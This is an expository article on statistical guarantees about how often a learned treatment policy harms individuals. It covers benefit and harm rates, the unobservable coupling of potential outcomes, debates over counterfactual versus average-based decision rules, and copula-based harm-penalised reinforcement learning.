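# Guarantees on how often a learned policy harms individuals

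## Policies, unseen outcomes and the harm rate

In statistics and machine learning, a policy is a rule that turns what a decision maker knows about a person into an action. A hospital might use one to choose which patients get a drug, and an employment office to choose which job seekers get counselling. The known facts, such as age, test results or work history, are the person's covariates, written X for a person drawn at random and x for a particular set of values. Analysts often fit a policy to data instead of writing it by hand, usually aiming for the best average outcome. The result is called a learned policy and written π̂, while π denotes a fixed policy.

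A policy can raise the average outcome and still leave many people worse off than if nobody had intervened, because gains to some people can outweigh losses to others. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of an intervention that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. A decision maker who looks only at the average would treat the whole group, although the harm rate would be 40%.

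### The average effect and the harm rate

The definitions come from the potential-outcomes framework, which is standard in causal inference. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and higher values are better. Most work on harm focuses on yes/no outcomes, with 1 for survival or a new job and 0 for death or continued unemployment. Writing outcomes this way assumes that the treatment comes in one version and that treating one person does not change another's outcome. Vaccination against an infectious disease, for instance, would violate the second assumption.

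Let μ1(x) be the mean outcome among people with covariates x if all were treated, and μ0(x) the mean if none were. The average effect is τ(x) = μ1(x) − μ0(x), often called the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). With yes/no outcomes, every person belongs to one of four types.

| Without treatment, Y(0) | With treatment, Y(1) | What treatment does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | helps |
| 1 | 0 | harms |
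| 1 | 1 | nothing (good outcome either way) |
| 0 | 0 | nothing (bad outcome either way) |

The benefit rate b(x) is the share of the first type among people with covariates x, and the harm rate h(x) is the share of the second. The people who do well with treatment are those it helps plus those who do well either way. The people who do well without it are those it would harm plus, again, those who do well either way. On subtraction the common part cancels:

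τ(x) = μ1(x) − μ0(x) = b(x) − h(x).

The average effect therefore determines the difference between the two rates but not their size. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, compare two subpopulations. In one, a drug helps 80% of people and harms 20%; in the other, it helps 60% and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is 0.6 in both. In an example from Mueller and Pearl's *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), the average effect is 0.28 for men and 0.279 for women, but the treatment harms 21% of the men and none of the women. Even a treatment with an average effect of zero can harm many people. If each person's outcomes with and without treatment were independent tosses of a fair coin, as in an example from Kallus's *What's the Harm?* (2022), treatment would leave a quarter of the population worse off.

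Dividing people into finer groups does not by itself solve this problem. As Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, the average effect within a subgroup still compares two means, whereas the harm rate depends on comparing two outcomes for the same individual.

For a policy that either treats (π(x) = 1) or does not (π(x) = 0), the harm rate is

H(π) = E[π(X) h(X)],

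where E stands for the average over the population. People whom the policy leaves untreated keep the outcome Y(0), so the policy cannot harm them, but they still count in the denominator. Suppose the two subpopulations of Wu and colleagues each make up half the population. Treating everyone raises the average outcome by 0.6 and gives a harm rate of 10%. Treating only the second group raises it by 0.3 and harms nobody. A decision maker with a harm limit α of 5%, meaning the largest harm rate that he or she will accept, would have to reject the first policy, although it gains twice as much.

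### Worse than what, and by how much

Harm is measured relative to a reference action, usually no treatment or current practice. The harm rate depends on the reference. In the 80/20 group, starting the drug harms 20% of people, while withdrawing it from people who already take it would harm 80%. Kallus therefore defines harm for a change from one policy to another, with "from treating nobody to treating everybody" as the basic case. When there are several treatments, *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) uses the existing standard of care as the reference.

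The comparison also has to stay within one outcome. Wu and colleagues discuss Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis. In a trial that randomised 1,690 patients, it cut deaths within 28 days by 6 percentage points from 31% in the control group, and US regulators approved it in 2001. A separate analysis then linked it to a 1.5% increase in serious bleeding, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2011 as evidence of adverse effects grew. Bleeding is a second outcome, and the trial could measure the drug's average effect on it directly. The harm rate for survival is the share of patients who would die on Xigris and live without it, which the mortality figures do not determine. There would be six fewer deaths per hundred patients if the drug saved six and killed none, but also if it saved sixteen and killed ten.

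In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) extend the idea to reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses actions repeatedly as a person's state changes. They rank the actions in advance, for example by how aggressive or costly they are, and measure harm against a reference action or what a reference policy would have chosen in the same state. In their opening example, four patients can each have surgery or medication at each of two steps, with medication as the reference. All four are in state 1 at the first step and state 2 at the second.

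Surgery gives the higher total at both steps, with 18 points at the first and 12 at the second, where medication would give 11. The policy with the best total therefore operates on everyone twice, scoring 30 with an average harm rate of 1/2. A policy that operates in state 1 and medicates in state 2 scores 29, with an average harm rate of 1/4. Medication is the reference, so it cannot harm anyone here, and the remaining 1/4 comes entirely from the first step. If the harm rate is averaged over the two steps, surgery must leave two of the four patients worse off each time. The second round of surgery therefore adds one point to the four patients' combined total and harms two of them.

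How much those two lose is a separate matter. Li and colleagues distinguish the harm rate, which records how often harm happens, from the harm value, the average size of the loss when people who suffer no harm count as zero. For an action a and a reference action a′, the harm value in state x is

E[(Y(a′) − Y(a)) · 1{Y(a) < Y(a′)} | X = x],

where the indicator 1{…} equals one if the person is worse off under a and zero otherwise. With yes/no outcomes every harm costs exactly one unit, so the two measures coincide. They come apart once outcomes have degrees, a case to which Yin, Liu and Geng (2016) extended the definitions of benefit and harm rates. A treatment that costs 20% of people one point each and a treatment that costs 2% of people ten points each have the same harm value, 0.2, but their harm rates differ tenfold. A limit on the harm rate alone would favour the second treatment, which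 may be the wrong choice if a ten-point loss is a catastrophe.

### One outcome per person

The reader can see all sixteen potential outcomes in the four-patient example because they are invented. A real hospital's records would be missing eight of them. A patient who has the operation does not also go through the same week without it, so we observe only one of Y(1) and Y(0) for each person.

The gap matters because harm depends on the unseen outcome as well as the observed one. In the second of Wu and colleagues' two groups, the drug does not affect 40% of people. If half of them do well either way and half do badly either way, then 20% of each group do well without the drug and 80% do well with it. Trials in the two groups would produce the same figures, up to sampling error, but the drug harms one person in five in the first group and nobody in the second.

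In an example from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), half of all patients recover untreated, and each of two treatments raises the recovery rate to 80%. The first treatment has no effect on some patients, who are resistant to it. A fifth of patients are allergic to the second, which prevents them from recovering. Half of these allergic patients would have recovered untreated, so the second treatment harms 10% of all patients, while the first harms none.

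These cases differ in their coupling, which is how each person's two potential outcomes go together. A larger trial reduces sampling error, but even a trial of unlimited size would not reveal the coupling in these examples. Kallus proves that the ambiguity disappears if and only if, for almost everyone whose action would change, the covariates perfectly predict the outcome under one of the two actions. Covariates are rarely that good in medicine and social policy, and without them the data can only narrow the harm rate to a range.

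Statisticians have known about the problem for decades, under several names. Yan and colleagues trace work on the quantity to a 1997 study by the economists Heckman, Smith and Clements of how the effects of social programmes vary between participants. Gadbury et al. (2004), in *Individual Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials with Binary Outcomes*, showed for clinical trials that randomisation does not identify the proportions of patients whom a treatment helps and harms, and derived bounds on them. In 2013 Shen, Jeong and colleagues, in *Treatment Benefit and Treatment Harm Rate to Characterize Heterogeneity in Treatment Effect*, proposed the two terms in their title and applied them to a trial of implantable defibrillators. In the same year Zhang and colleagues, to whom Jin and Egami credit the term "harm rate", extended the bounds to use covariates. According to Liang and Wu (2025), in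 *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, the methods in both 2013 papers can also identify a single value, but only by assuming that the two potential outcomes are independent given the covariates, which no data can test. Kallus renamed the quantity the "fraction negatively affected", proved the tightest bounds that covariates allow, and extended its study to online platforms and job counselling. Later papers use both "harm rate" and "fraction negatively affected".

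Not everyone accepts that harm should depend on a pair of outcomes that nobody can see together. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), Sarvet and Stensrud set out a rival "interventionist" definition, on which a treatment harms a patient if the expected outcome for people with the same relevant features is worse with it than without it. Experiments can measure this difference. On this definition the drug harms nobody in the 80/20 group, since everyone in it has an expected gain of 0.6.

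### What the data must satisfy

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so treated and untreated people with covariates x are alike apart from the treatment. Their mean outcomes therefore estimate μ1(x) and μ0(x), which determine the average effect τ(x) and the average outcome of any policy that uses the same covariates.

Records of ordinary practice support the same estimates only under two further conditions. The first, no unmeasured confounding (also "unconfoundedness"), requires that treatment be unrelated to potential outcomes among people with the same covariates. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to patients who look frail, and the records do not include frailty. The treated patients will do worse for reasons that have nothing to do with the drug, and the estimated effect will be too low. In a sequence of decisions, the condition must hold at every step, for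 the next state as well as the outcome. Liang and Wu note that the condition is untestable, and Li and colleagues list its possible failure first among the open problems of their method.

The second condition, overlap, requires that people with any given set of covariates have some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it. If no patient over eighty received the drug, the records contain no data for estimating μ1(x) at that age. A trial's designers also know each person's probability of treatment (the propensity score), while users of observational records have to estimate it. Neither condition restricts the coupling, so records that satisfy both leave the same range of possible harm rates as a trial would.

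A claim about a learned policy has to deal with chance as well, and chance enters in two places. One is the data used for learning. A different sample of patients would have led to a different π̂, so the learned policy's harm rate, H(π̂), is itself a random quantity. The other is the person whom the policy meets next, who may or may not be someone the treatment would harm. Jin and Egami require that

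P(Y(π̂(X)) < Y(0)) ≤ α

for a new person from the same population as the data, with the probability taken over both sources at once. At α = 5%, a policy applied to 1,000 new people would then harm at most 50 of them in expectation. Some unlucky samples could still produce a policy that harms more, and a stricter kind of guarantee would instead keep H(π̂) itself below α for all but a small fraction of the samples that the analyst might have drawn.

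## The case for judging a policy by its average outcome

Guarantees that hold for all but a small fraction of samples already exist for the average outcome. As Scauda, Freidling and Zhao note in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026), researchers commonly judge a learned policy by its regret. Let V(π) = E[Y(π(X))] be the average outcome under a policy, also called its value, and let π* be the best policy among those the analyst considers. Regret is the shortfall V(π*) − V(π̂), and the standard guarantee has the form

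P(V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ r) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the samples from which the analyst might have learned π̂.

A simple case shows where r comes from. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets the treatment in a trial of n people, outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants to choose among M candidate policies. For each candidate, the analyst takes the people whose treatment happened to match the policy's choice, adds up their outcomes and divides by n/2, because about half of the people will match. The result estimates V(π). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent terms strays from its mean, all M estimates lie within

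ε = √(2 ln(2M/δ) / n)

of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. If they do, choosing the candidate with the highest estimate costs at most 2ε, since the estimates can flatter the winner by ε and undersell the best policy by ε. With 100 candidates, δ = 5% and 10,000 people, r is about 0.08. With a million people it is about 0.008.

A high-confidence guarantee on harm, P(H(π̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ, has the same form as one on regret but bounds the harm rate instead. The difference matters when a drug helps 80% of a group and harms 20%. Treating everyone in that group gives the best average outcome, so the policy has zero regret, but its harm rate is 20%. A larger sample will not change either figure.

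### Why averages do not fix the harm rate

For yes/no outcomes the proof uses the same four types of person as before. Let g be the share who do well either way and d the share who do badly either way, so that

μ1 = b + g and μ0 = h + g.

If we add k to both b and h and subtract k from g and d, the four shares still sum to one. The mean outcome with treatment becomes (b + k) + (g − k), which still equals μ1, and μ0 is unchanged for the same reason. So the average effect stays the same, as do the value and regret of any policy that uses these covariates, but the harm rate rises by k. The only limit on k is that no share can fall below zero.

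Richens and colleagues prove a version for outcomes that vary by degree. The expected gain from an action, relative to the reference action, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, so adding the same amount to both does not change the expected gain. Someone who maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit.

Safety constraints that look stricter have the same limitation. In reinforcement learning, a common constraint caps expected cost. Another, borrowed from finance, caps the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost among a set share of the worst cases, such as the worst 20%. For example, if ten patients would spend between one and ten days in hospital without treatment, we can compare two ways their stays with treatment might match up with those.

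| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days without treatment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Days with treatment, coupling A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Days with treatment, coupling B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

Under either coupling, treatment cuts the average stay from 5.5 days to 4.5 and the 20% CVaR, here the average of the two longest stays, from 9.5 days to 8.5. But under coupling A everyone goes home a day earlier, while under coupling B eight patients out of ten stay a day longer and two go home nine days earlier. The harm rate is zero under A and 80% under B. Expected cost and CVaR depend only on the distribution of stays under the policy, so limiting them cannot distinguish A from B. An analyst could instead apply CVaR to each patient's change in length of stay. The worst-off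 fifth would then go home a day earlier under A and a day later under B, but this measure depends on the coupling, and no trial could estimate it.

An example from Richens and colleagues shows that penalising variance does not help either. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her software assistant can scale the investment by any factor up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises expected return scales up by 20, so a $100 loss would become a $2,000 loss. One that also penalises variance never chooses the free $10, whatever the size of the penalty, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. The variance penalty counts the market's ordinary swings as if the assistant had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm relative to leaving the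 investment alone never lowers Alice's expected return. It either scales up or takes the $10, depending on the size of the penalty.

### Why some statisticians stay with averages

People who favor judging a policy by its average outcome can accept this mathematics and still argue that if no experiment can distinguish coupling A from coupling B, a decision should not depend on which one is true.

Dawid and Senn (2023) give the most uncompromising version of this case in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. Their rule is to treat a patient whenever the probability of recovery, given everything known about that patient, is higher with treatment than without it. If doses are scarce, the patients for whom treatment has the largest average effect go first. Over a large number of patients, no other rule that uses the same information produces more recoveries, and they find it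 hard to see how a doctor could ethically justify a rule that produces fewer.

They also doubt that the pair Y(1), Y(0) refers to anything. Unless the world is deterministic, a patient has no definite outcome under the treatment he did not get, and even in a deterministic world that outcome may depend on events after the treatment. In any case, doctors have to act on limited information, which gives them probabilities. Someone who rejects this view of determinism can still accept the argument about recoveries, which depends only on the two recovery rates.

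In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud focus more on accountability. They endorse neither approach but list several drawbacks of building harm into the objective. One is that nobody can audit the result. A health service can count how many patients died under a policy, but no patient ever learns whether the treatment harmed them, so observation can never settle which of two policies did better by a counterfactual standard. Another is that the analyst must decide how to handle the range of harm rates that the data allow, a choice that doesn't arise when policies are judged by averages. Planning for the worst case, minimising the largest possible regret and averaging over a prior can all lead to different decisions, even with unlimited data.

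The same paper contains the bluntest objection to harm limits, that "more people will die". When the outcome is survival, a limit on harm is a constraint on a maximisation problem, and a constraint can never raise the maximum. The objection therefore holds whenever the limit changes a decision. It is decisive only if a death the doctor caused counts the same as a death the doctor failed to prevent, which supporters of harm limits deny.

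Medical ethics does not clearly favour either side. "First, do no harm" sounds like a rule about individuals. But Sarvet and Stensrud point out that if two treatments have the same death rate in a trial, doctors may regard both as acceptable care, even though some patients may die on one but would have lived on the other. By that standard, the maxim forbids harm in their interventionist sense, meaning a worse expected outcome.

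### Mueller and Pearl's example

Mueller and Pearl start from the patient's point of view. Suppose 10% of people die in each arm of a trial. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of people and kill another 10%. A policy maker may not care which. But suppose the drug also relieves pain for a while. If it has no effect on survival, everyone in pain would want it. If it kills one person in ten, people with mild pain would refuse it, and only those in desperate pain might take it.

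Their main example is the one in which the treatment has almost the same average effect on men and women. It combines a trial with a survey of what people did once they could choose for themselves.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: survival with the drug | 48.9% | 49% |
| Trial: survival without the drug | 21% | 21% |
| Survey: share who chose the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Survey: survival among those who chose it | 27% | 70% |
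| Survey: survival among those who avoided it | 70% | 70% |

One can work out the coupling from the survey by assuming that people in the trial would have made the same choices as those surveyed, and that a drug works the same way whether or not a person chose it.

Among men, 70% would choose the drug, and 70% of those survive on it, which is 49% of all men. The survival rate is also 49% when the trial gives the drug to all men, so those who would have avoided it must all die when they get it. These men make up 30% of all men, and 70% of them survive without the drug, so the drug kills 21% of all men. By the same reasoning, the men who would choose the drug all die without it, so the drug saves 49% of all men.

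Only 18.9% of women would both choose the drug and survive on it. In the trial, 48.9% of women given the drug survived. The difference is 30 points, which equals the share of women who would have avoided the drug. All of those women would survive on it, so the drug harms no women and saves 27.9%. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take it without hesitation, while a man has a hard decision to make. They add that the finding gives researchers a reason to look for a marker of the men at risk. If doctors could use one to withhold the drug from those men, 70% of all men would survive, against 49% if every man took it.

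Dawid and Senn reply that the calculation gives a doctor no good reason to withhold the drug from men in general. They imagine a doctor who takes "do no harm" to mean that the benefit rate must be at least three times the harm rate. For men the benefit rate is 49% and the harm rate is 21%, so the drug fails this test and no man gets it. As a result, 210 of every 1,000 men survive, compared with 490 if all of them had taken the drug. The drug would pass if the benefit rate had to be only twice the harm rate, so the decision depends on how much more weight the doctor gives to harm than to benefit, which no data can determine.

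The numbers also determine the harm rate exactly only because every man is certain to die under the option he would have rejected. This would require patients to be implausibly good at avoiding the fatal option. Mueller and Pearl call the example "an extreme case concocted to explain the origin of the bound-narrowing effect". When Dawid and Senn keep the trial results but use less extreme survey figures, the harm rate could lie anywhere between 0 and 12%.

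Combining the two data sets is also a weak point, because it requires trial patients and survey patients to be alike in which treatment they would choose and in how they would fare. Dawid and Senn cite TARGET, a study of osteoarthritis drugs in which some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. Although the two parts had nearly identical protocols, their patients differed at the start, and the patients who took lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two parts. A trial and a survey are likely to differ more. Mueller and Pearl assume ideal studies throughout and acknowledge that selection and placebo effects would need separate corrections.

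The most constructive reply is Sarvet and Stensrud's *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024). The survey records what each patient would choose, a covariate that the analysis of averages had ignored. The drug raises survival by 70 percentage points among men who would choose it and lowers survival by 70 points among men who would avoid it. A doctor can therefore ask each man what he would prefer and follow the ordinary rule of treating him if the average effect among men with his preference is positive, which requires no counterfactual reasoning. The doctor then treats the first group and not the second, so survival among men rises to 70% and the drug harms nobody.

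Sarvet and Stensrud then prove a general version of this result. For a yes/no outcome, and provided that the two data sets are compatible, the combined data imply that treatment harms someone if and only if they imply a negative average effect in at least one of two groups, those who would choose the treatment and those who would not. Mueller and Pearl had called the counterfactual approach "vital for effective decision-making policies" and compared it to the use of imaginary numbers in engineering. The theorem shows that detecting harm does not require this approach. It does not cover limiting harm, which depends on the largest harm rate that the data allow. In the 80/20 group, the smallest harm rate consistent with a trial is zero, so neither kind of analysis would detect the harm there.

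Scauda and colleagues think that whether to treat the men may have no good answer at the level of the individual, so they ask instead who a policy maker should treat first if there is not enough of the drug for everyone. The average effect is almost the same for both sexes, at 28 points for men and 27.9 for women, but they consider it uncontroversial that women should come first. This is the strongest use of the example against averages, because putting women first leads to almost no extra deaths. Their own method, like other treatment rules that limit worst-case harm, builds on the same idea.

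### What happens when harm gets its own weight

The two camps' rules are more alike than the tone of their exchanges suggests. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) read Mueller and Pearl as generalising the standard rule. Suppose a doctor treats when b > (1 + β)h, where β is a harm penalty. If β is zero, the doctor treats when the average effect, b − h, is positive, as Dawid and Senn recommend, so the camps disagree only about whether β may exceed zero.

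Once it does, the data no longer determine the decision. Suppose treatment gains one unit for each person it helps, loses 1 + β for each person it harms, and changes nothing for the rest. Adding k to both the benefit rate and the harm rate, as in the proof above, changes the expected gain by k − (1 + β)k = −βk. The averages have not moved, but the objective has. In general, if G stands for the gain from treating each type of person, the expected gain stays put under this change only when

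G(helped) + G(harmed) = G(fine either way) + G(ill either way),

a condition that Li and Pearl named "gain equality".

According to Scauda and colleagues, Koch and Imai (2025) showed that the data identify a single value for differences in expected counterfactual loss exactly when the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome. Some losses that depend on unseen outcomes are additive. For example, a hospital could add a penalty c for every treated patient who would have recovered without treatment. It could not tell which patients those were, but the average penalty among treated patients with covariates x would be cμ0(x), which a trial can estimate. An extra penalty on harm is not additive, because harm depends on both potential outcomes together. The argument from identifiability therefore applies to the harm penalty, but it does not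 rule out every counterfactual objective.

A harm penalty may also lead to bad choices even when the coupling is known. *The Application Matters* (2026) describes a player who is forced to play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber gun and is then offered a seven-chamber gun instead. Switching lowers the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7. If the two games are independent, the switch saves a player who would have died with the first gun with probability 6/42, and kills one who would have lived with probability 5/42. Anyone who gives a harm more than 1.2 times the weight of a benefit should therefore refuse the safer gun. Few people would, which suggests that the penalty is poorly suited to cases where the "harm" is only bad luck in a new random draw.

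With several treatments and graded outcomes, comparisons of harm can form a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud, in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, give an example involving latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest keep the latent infection. On strong antibiotics, half of the patients are cured but have side effects, and half develop extensively resistant tuberculosis. On weak antibiotics, one in six is cured without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant form.

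Under any coupling, strong antibiotics leave at least as many patients better off as worse off compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones. Yet a hospital that used this test to switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, would leave at least two thirds of its patients worse off than with no treatment. If the six outcomes score one to six points in order of severity, all three options average 3.5.

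The circle arises because a count of harms ignores their size and because the reference changes at each step. If the hospital always measured harm against no treatment, each drug would have one harm rate and the ranking could not loop. The problem also doesn't arise with yes/no outcomes and equal weights. Expected utility avoids it too, but the ranking then depends on how the outcomes are scored. Sawant and Stensrud show that different scores, all respecting the order of the outcomes, can put the three treatments in any order.

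How much a harm penalty reduces average benefit in practice is an empirical question, and Richens and colleagues offer one estimate. They took a published model of how the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole reduces symptoms at different doses, fitted to data from randomised trials, and measured harm against a dose of zero. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With a harm penalty of 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the optimum, small improvements in symptoms came with steep increases in harm, so a lower dose could halve the harm value with a 0.2% loss of average effect, or cut it by 90% with a 2% loss. If figures like these were typical, the objection that harm limits lead to many deaths would be much weaker.

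Richens and colleagues also prove that no objective based only on actions, covariates and actual outcomes can avoid needless harm in every environment. For any such objective, under mild conditions on what patients care about, some change in how outcomes arise will make even a retrained policy choose an action that does more harm than an alternative with at least as good an average outcome. In the dose model, a penalty on variance looks safe because it favours lower doses. But if untreated patients' symptoms become erratic and higher doses steady them, the penalty favours a dose with less benefit and more harm than the dose with the best average outcome. The theorem shows that such changes exist, but not how often they occur.

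The calculations of harm in the aripiprazole study also depend on how the model links the same patient's responses at different doses. The model holds the patient's random factors fixed across doses, and the trials could not establish this link. A different model could fit the trial results equally well and give a different figure for the harm avoided.

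## Assuming a link between outcomes and penalising estimated harm

Like the aripiprazole model, Li and colleagues' method relies on an assumed coupling. They describe the coupling with a copula, a function that joins two distributions into one, and use it to estimate how many people each action would harm. They then subtract a penalty for the estimated harm from the outcomes in the data and run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the adjusted data.

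### From a correlation to a harm rate

A copula links the ranks of a patient's outcomes under different treatments, which supplies the coupling that analysts cannot learn from data. If a patient's outcome with medication beats 90% of all outcomes with medication, it has a rank of 0.9. One copula would also give the same patient a rank of 0.9 with surgery, while another would make the two ranks independent. Sklar's theorem (1959) shows that some copula describes any possible coupling, so the analyst assumes nothing until picking a particular one.

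Li and colleagues pick the Gaussian copula, in which a single number, the correlation ρ, sets the strength of the link. Let r(x, a) be the mean outcome of action a in state x and σ(x, a) its standard deviation. If the outcomes are also normally distributed, the difference Y(a) − Y(a′) between an action and the reference action is normal too. Its mean is r(x, a) − r(x, a′) and its standard deviation is

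s = √(σ²(x, a) + σ²(x, a′) − 2ρσ(x, a)σ(x, a′)).

The action harms a person when the difference is negative, so the harm rate is

h(x, a) = Φ((r(x, a′) − r(x, a)) / s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The main text of the paper presents this as the formula for a Gaussian copula, but the derivation also uses normal outcomes, which the copula does not imply.

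For example, suppose a treatment raises the mean outcome by one point, and outcomes have a standard deviation of two points both with and without it.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the difference | Harm rate | Harm value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 36% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

All three rows are consistent with the same trial. At ρ = 1, everyone keeps the same rank and gains exactly one point. But perfect correlation does not always rule out harm. If the standard deviation were three points with treatment and two without, s would be 1 and the harm rate 16%, because the treatment would widen the spread of outcomes and make those at the bottom worse off.

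The analyst has to supply both the copula and its correlation. He and Li (2026), in *Causal inference with ordinal outcomes*, use copulas for ordered outcomes such as stages of a disease, and stress that the data identify neither the copula nor its correlation. They suggest using medical knowledge to choose the type of copula. For instance, a Gumbel copula suits cases where patients who do very well on one treatment also tend to do very well on the other. The analyst then varies the correlation and plots the result. The steeper the curve, the more the conclusion depends on the strength of the link. Li and colleagues also recommend varying ρ over a plausible range.

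Such a curve usually covers a much narrower range of harm rates than the data allow. He and Li count this as an advantage because the full range is often too wide to be useful, but the narrowing comes from assuming a Gaussian copula. In the example above, lowering ρ to −1 raises the harm rate only to 40%, while the same two distributions allow a harm rate of about 80% without that assumption. Most people would then lose a little while a few gained a lot, as in coupling B of the hospital example, and no value of ρ produces that pattern.

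Yes/no outcomes can be modelled by assuming that each person has two hidden health scores, one with the drug and one without, and that the outcome is good when the score passes a threshold. A Gaussian copula then links the two scores. In the 80/20 group, where 20% of people do well without the drug and 80% with it, a correlation of 0 would give a harm rate of 4%, and a correlation of 1 would give zero. The true rate of 20% requires a correlation of −1, since the people who do well without the drug must be exactly those who do badly with it. An analyst who considered only correlations from 0 to 1 would therefore estimate a harm rate of at most 4%.

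One of the methods that Jin and Egami tested keeps to its harm limit only if the two potential outcomes are not negatively correlated given the covariates. When they simulated the most harmful negative coupling, the method's harm rate far exceeded the limit. In two of their settings, the data also lacked relevant covariates, which made the method's estimates inconsistent.

### Penalising harm and learning a policy

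Once they have a harm rate for every state and action, Li and colleagues replace the outcome with a penalised one,

R(a) = Y(a) − β · h(x, a).

A penalty on the harm rate subtracts β points for each expected case of harm, whether the person loses a little or a lot. Li and colleagues give a second version that penalises the harm value instead. Richens and colleagues proposed a similar objective in *Counterfactual Harm*, also with a penalty on the harm value.

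In their four-patient example, the second round of surgery gains a quarter of a point per patient but harms half the patients, so the penalty is β/2 per patient. The penalised policy therefore switches to medication at that step once β exceeds 0.5.

The method has two stages, the first of which estimates harm. For each action, the analyst regresses outcomes on states to estimate the mean, then regresses the squared errors on states to estimate the variance. The analyst puts both estimates and the chosen ρ into the formula to get an estimated harm rate for each record, then subtracts β times this rate from the recorded outcome. Outcomes of people who received the reference action do not change.

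The second stage is fitted Q-iteration, a common algorithm for learning a policy from existing records. It estimates the Q-function, Q(x, a), which is the total penalised outcome from taking action a in state x and choosing the best actions afterwards. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of each later step, and at γ = 0 only the present step counts. From N people observed over T steps, the analyst pools n = NT records, each with a state, an action, a penalised outcome and the next state. The algorithm then runs as follows:

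1. Start with a guess, such as Q = 0 everywhere.
2. For each record, take the highest value that the current guess gives to any action in the next state, multiply it by γ, and add it to the penalised outcome.
3. Regress these totals on states and actions to get a new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a fresh batch of records each time, for K rounds.

In each state, the learned policy chooses the action with the highest estimated value. An analyst could use another algorithm in the second stage, because the first stage changes only the outcomes in the data set.

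A decision maker may prefer to set a harm limit. Li and colleagues show that the best penalised policy also has the best average outcome among all policies that do no more harm than it does. Each β therefore corresponds to a harm limit, but finding that limit requires solving the problem. Someone who wants a harm rate of at most 5% would have to try different penalties and estimate the harm each time. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker instead constrain counterfactual harm directly in *Do no harm* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning for control. They are concerned that ordinary safety constraints may penalise a policy for violations that were already unavoidable in its starting state.

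### The conditions

The guarantees of Li and colleagues rest on eight conditions.

| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Markov data | Given the present state and action, earlier history does not help to predict the next state or the mean outcome, and these relationships stay the same over time. |
| No unmeasured confounding | As described earlier, at every step. |
| Known copula | The analyst has the right type of copula and the right correlation. |
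| Closed linear class | The algorithm looks for Q among weighted sums of d known features. Applying step 2 to any such sum, and averaging out chance, gives another such sum. |
| Feature coverage | The records vary enough in every combination of features for a regression to tell their effects apart. A number λ0 > 0 measures how much they vary. |
| Bounded outcomes | No outcome is larger than M in absolute value. |
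| Uniformly accurate harm estimates | The estimated harm rate is close to the true one in every state and for every action at once, with an error of order ε. |
| Margin condition | The best and second-best actions are rarely almost equal in value. |

Li and colleagues call the fourth, fifth and sixth assumptions mild and standard, and papers on fitted Q-iteration often make them, but a harm penalty makes them more demanding. Starting from Q = 0, step 2 returns the penalised outcome. A class that is closed in the required sense must therefore contain the function r(x, a) − βh(x, a), so the penalised outcome has to be a weighted sum of the chosen features. The harm rate is a normal probability of a ratio, so a model that is linear in the mean outcome will not generally meet this requirement. Bounded outcomes also conflict with the harm formula, which assumes a normal distribution and therefore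 unbounded outcomes. An analyst could treat the normal distribution as an approximation, but would then have to include the resulting error in ε.

Good coverage of the features does not remove the need for closure. Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite proofs that, without closure, the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of features or the length of the horizon, even if the true Q-function is linear and the records cover every feature well. In fitted Q-iteration, each regression fits a target built from the previous regression, so a target outside the class can introduce an error that later rounds carry forward.

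The accuracy of the harm estimates depends heavily on the number of covariates. Li and colleagues note that for a harm rate with s degrees of smoothness and p covariates, the best achievable rate for the largest error is

(log N / N)^(s/(2s + p)).

With N = 10,000 people and s = 2, this expression is about 0.06 for one covariate and 0.37 for ten, before it is multiplied by an unknown constant. A harm rate lies between 0 and 1, so with ten covariates the guarantee would provide very little information unless the analyst could assume a simpler model.

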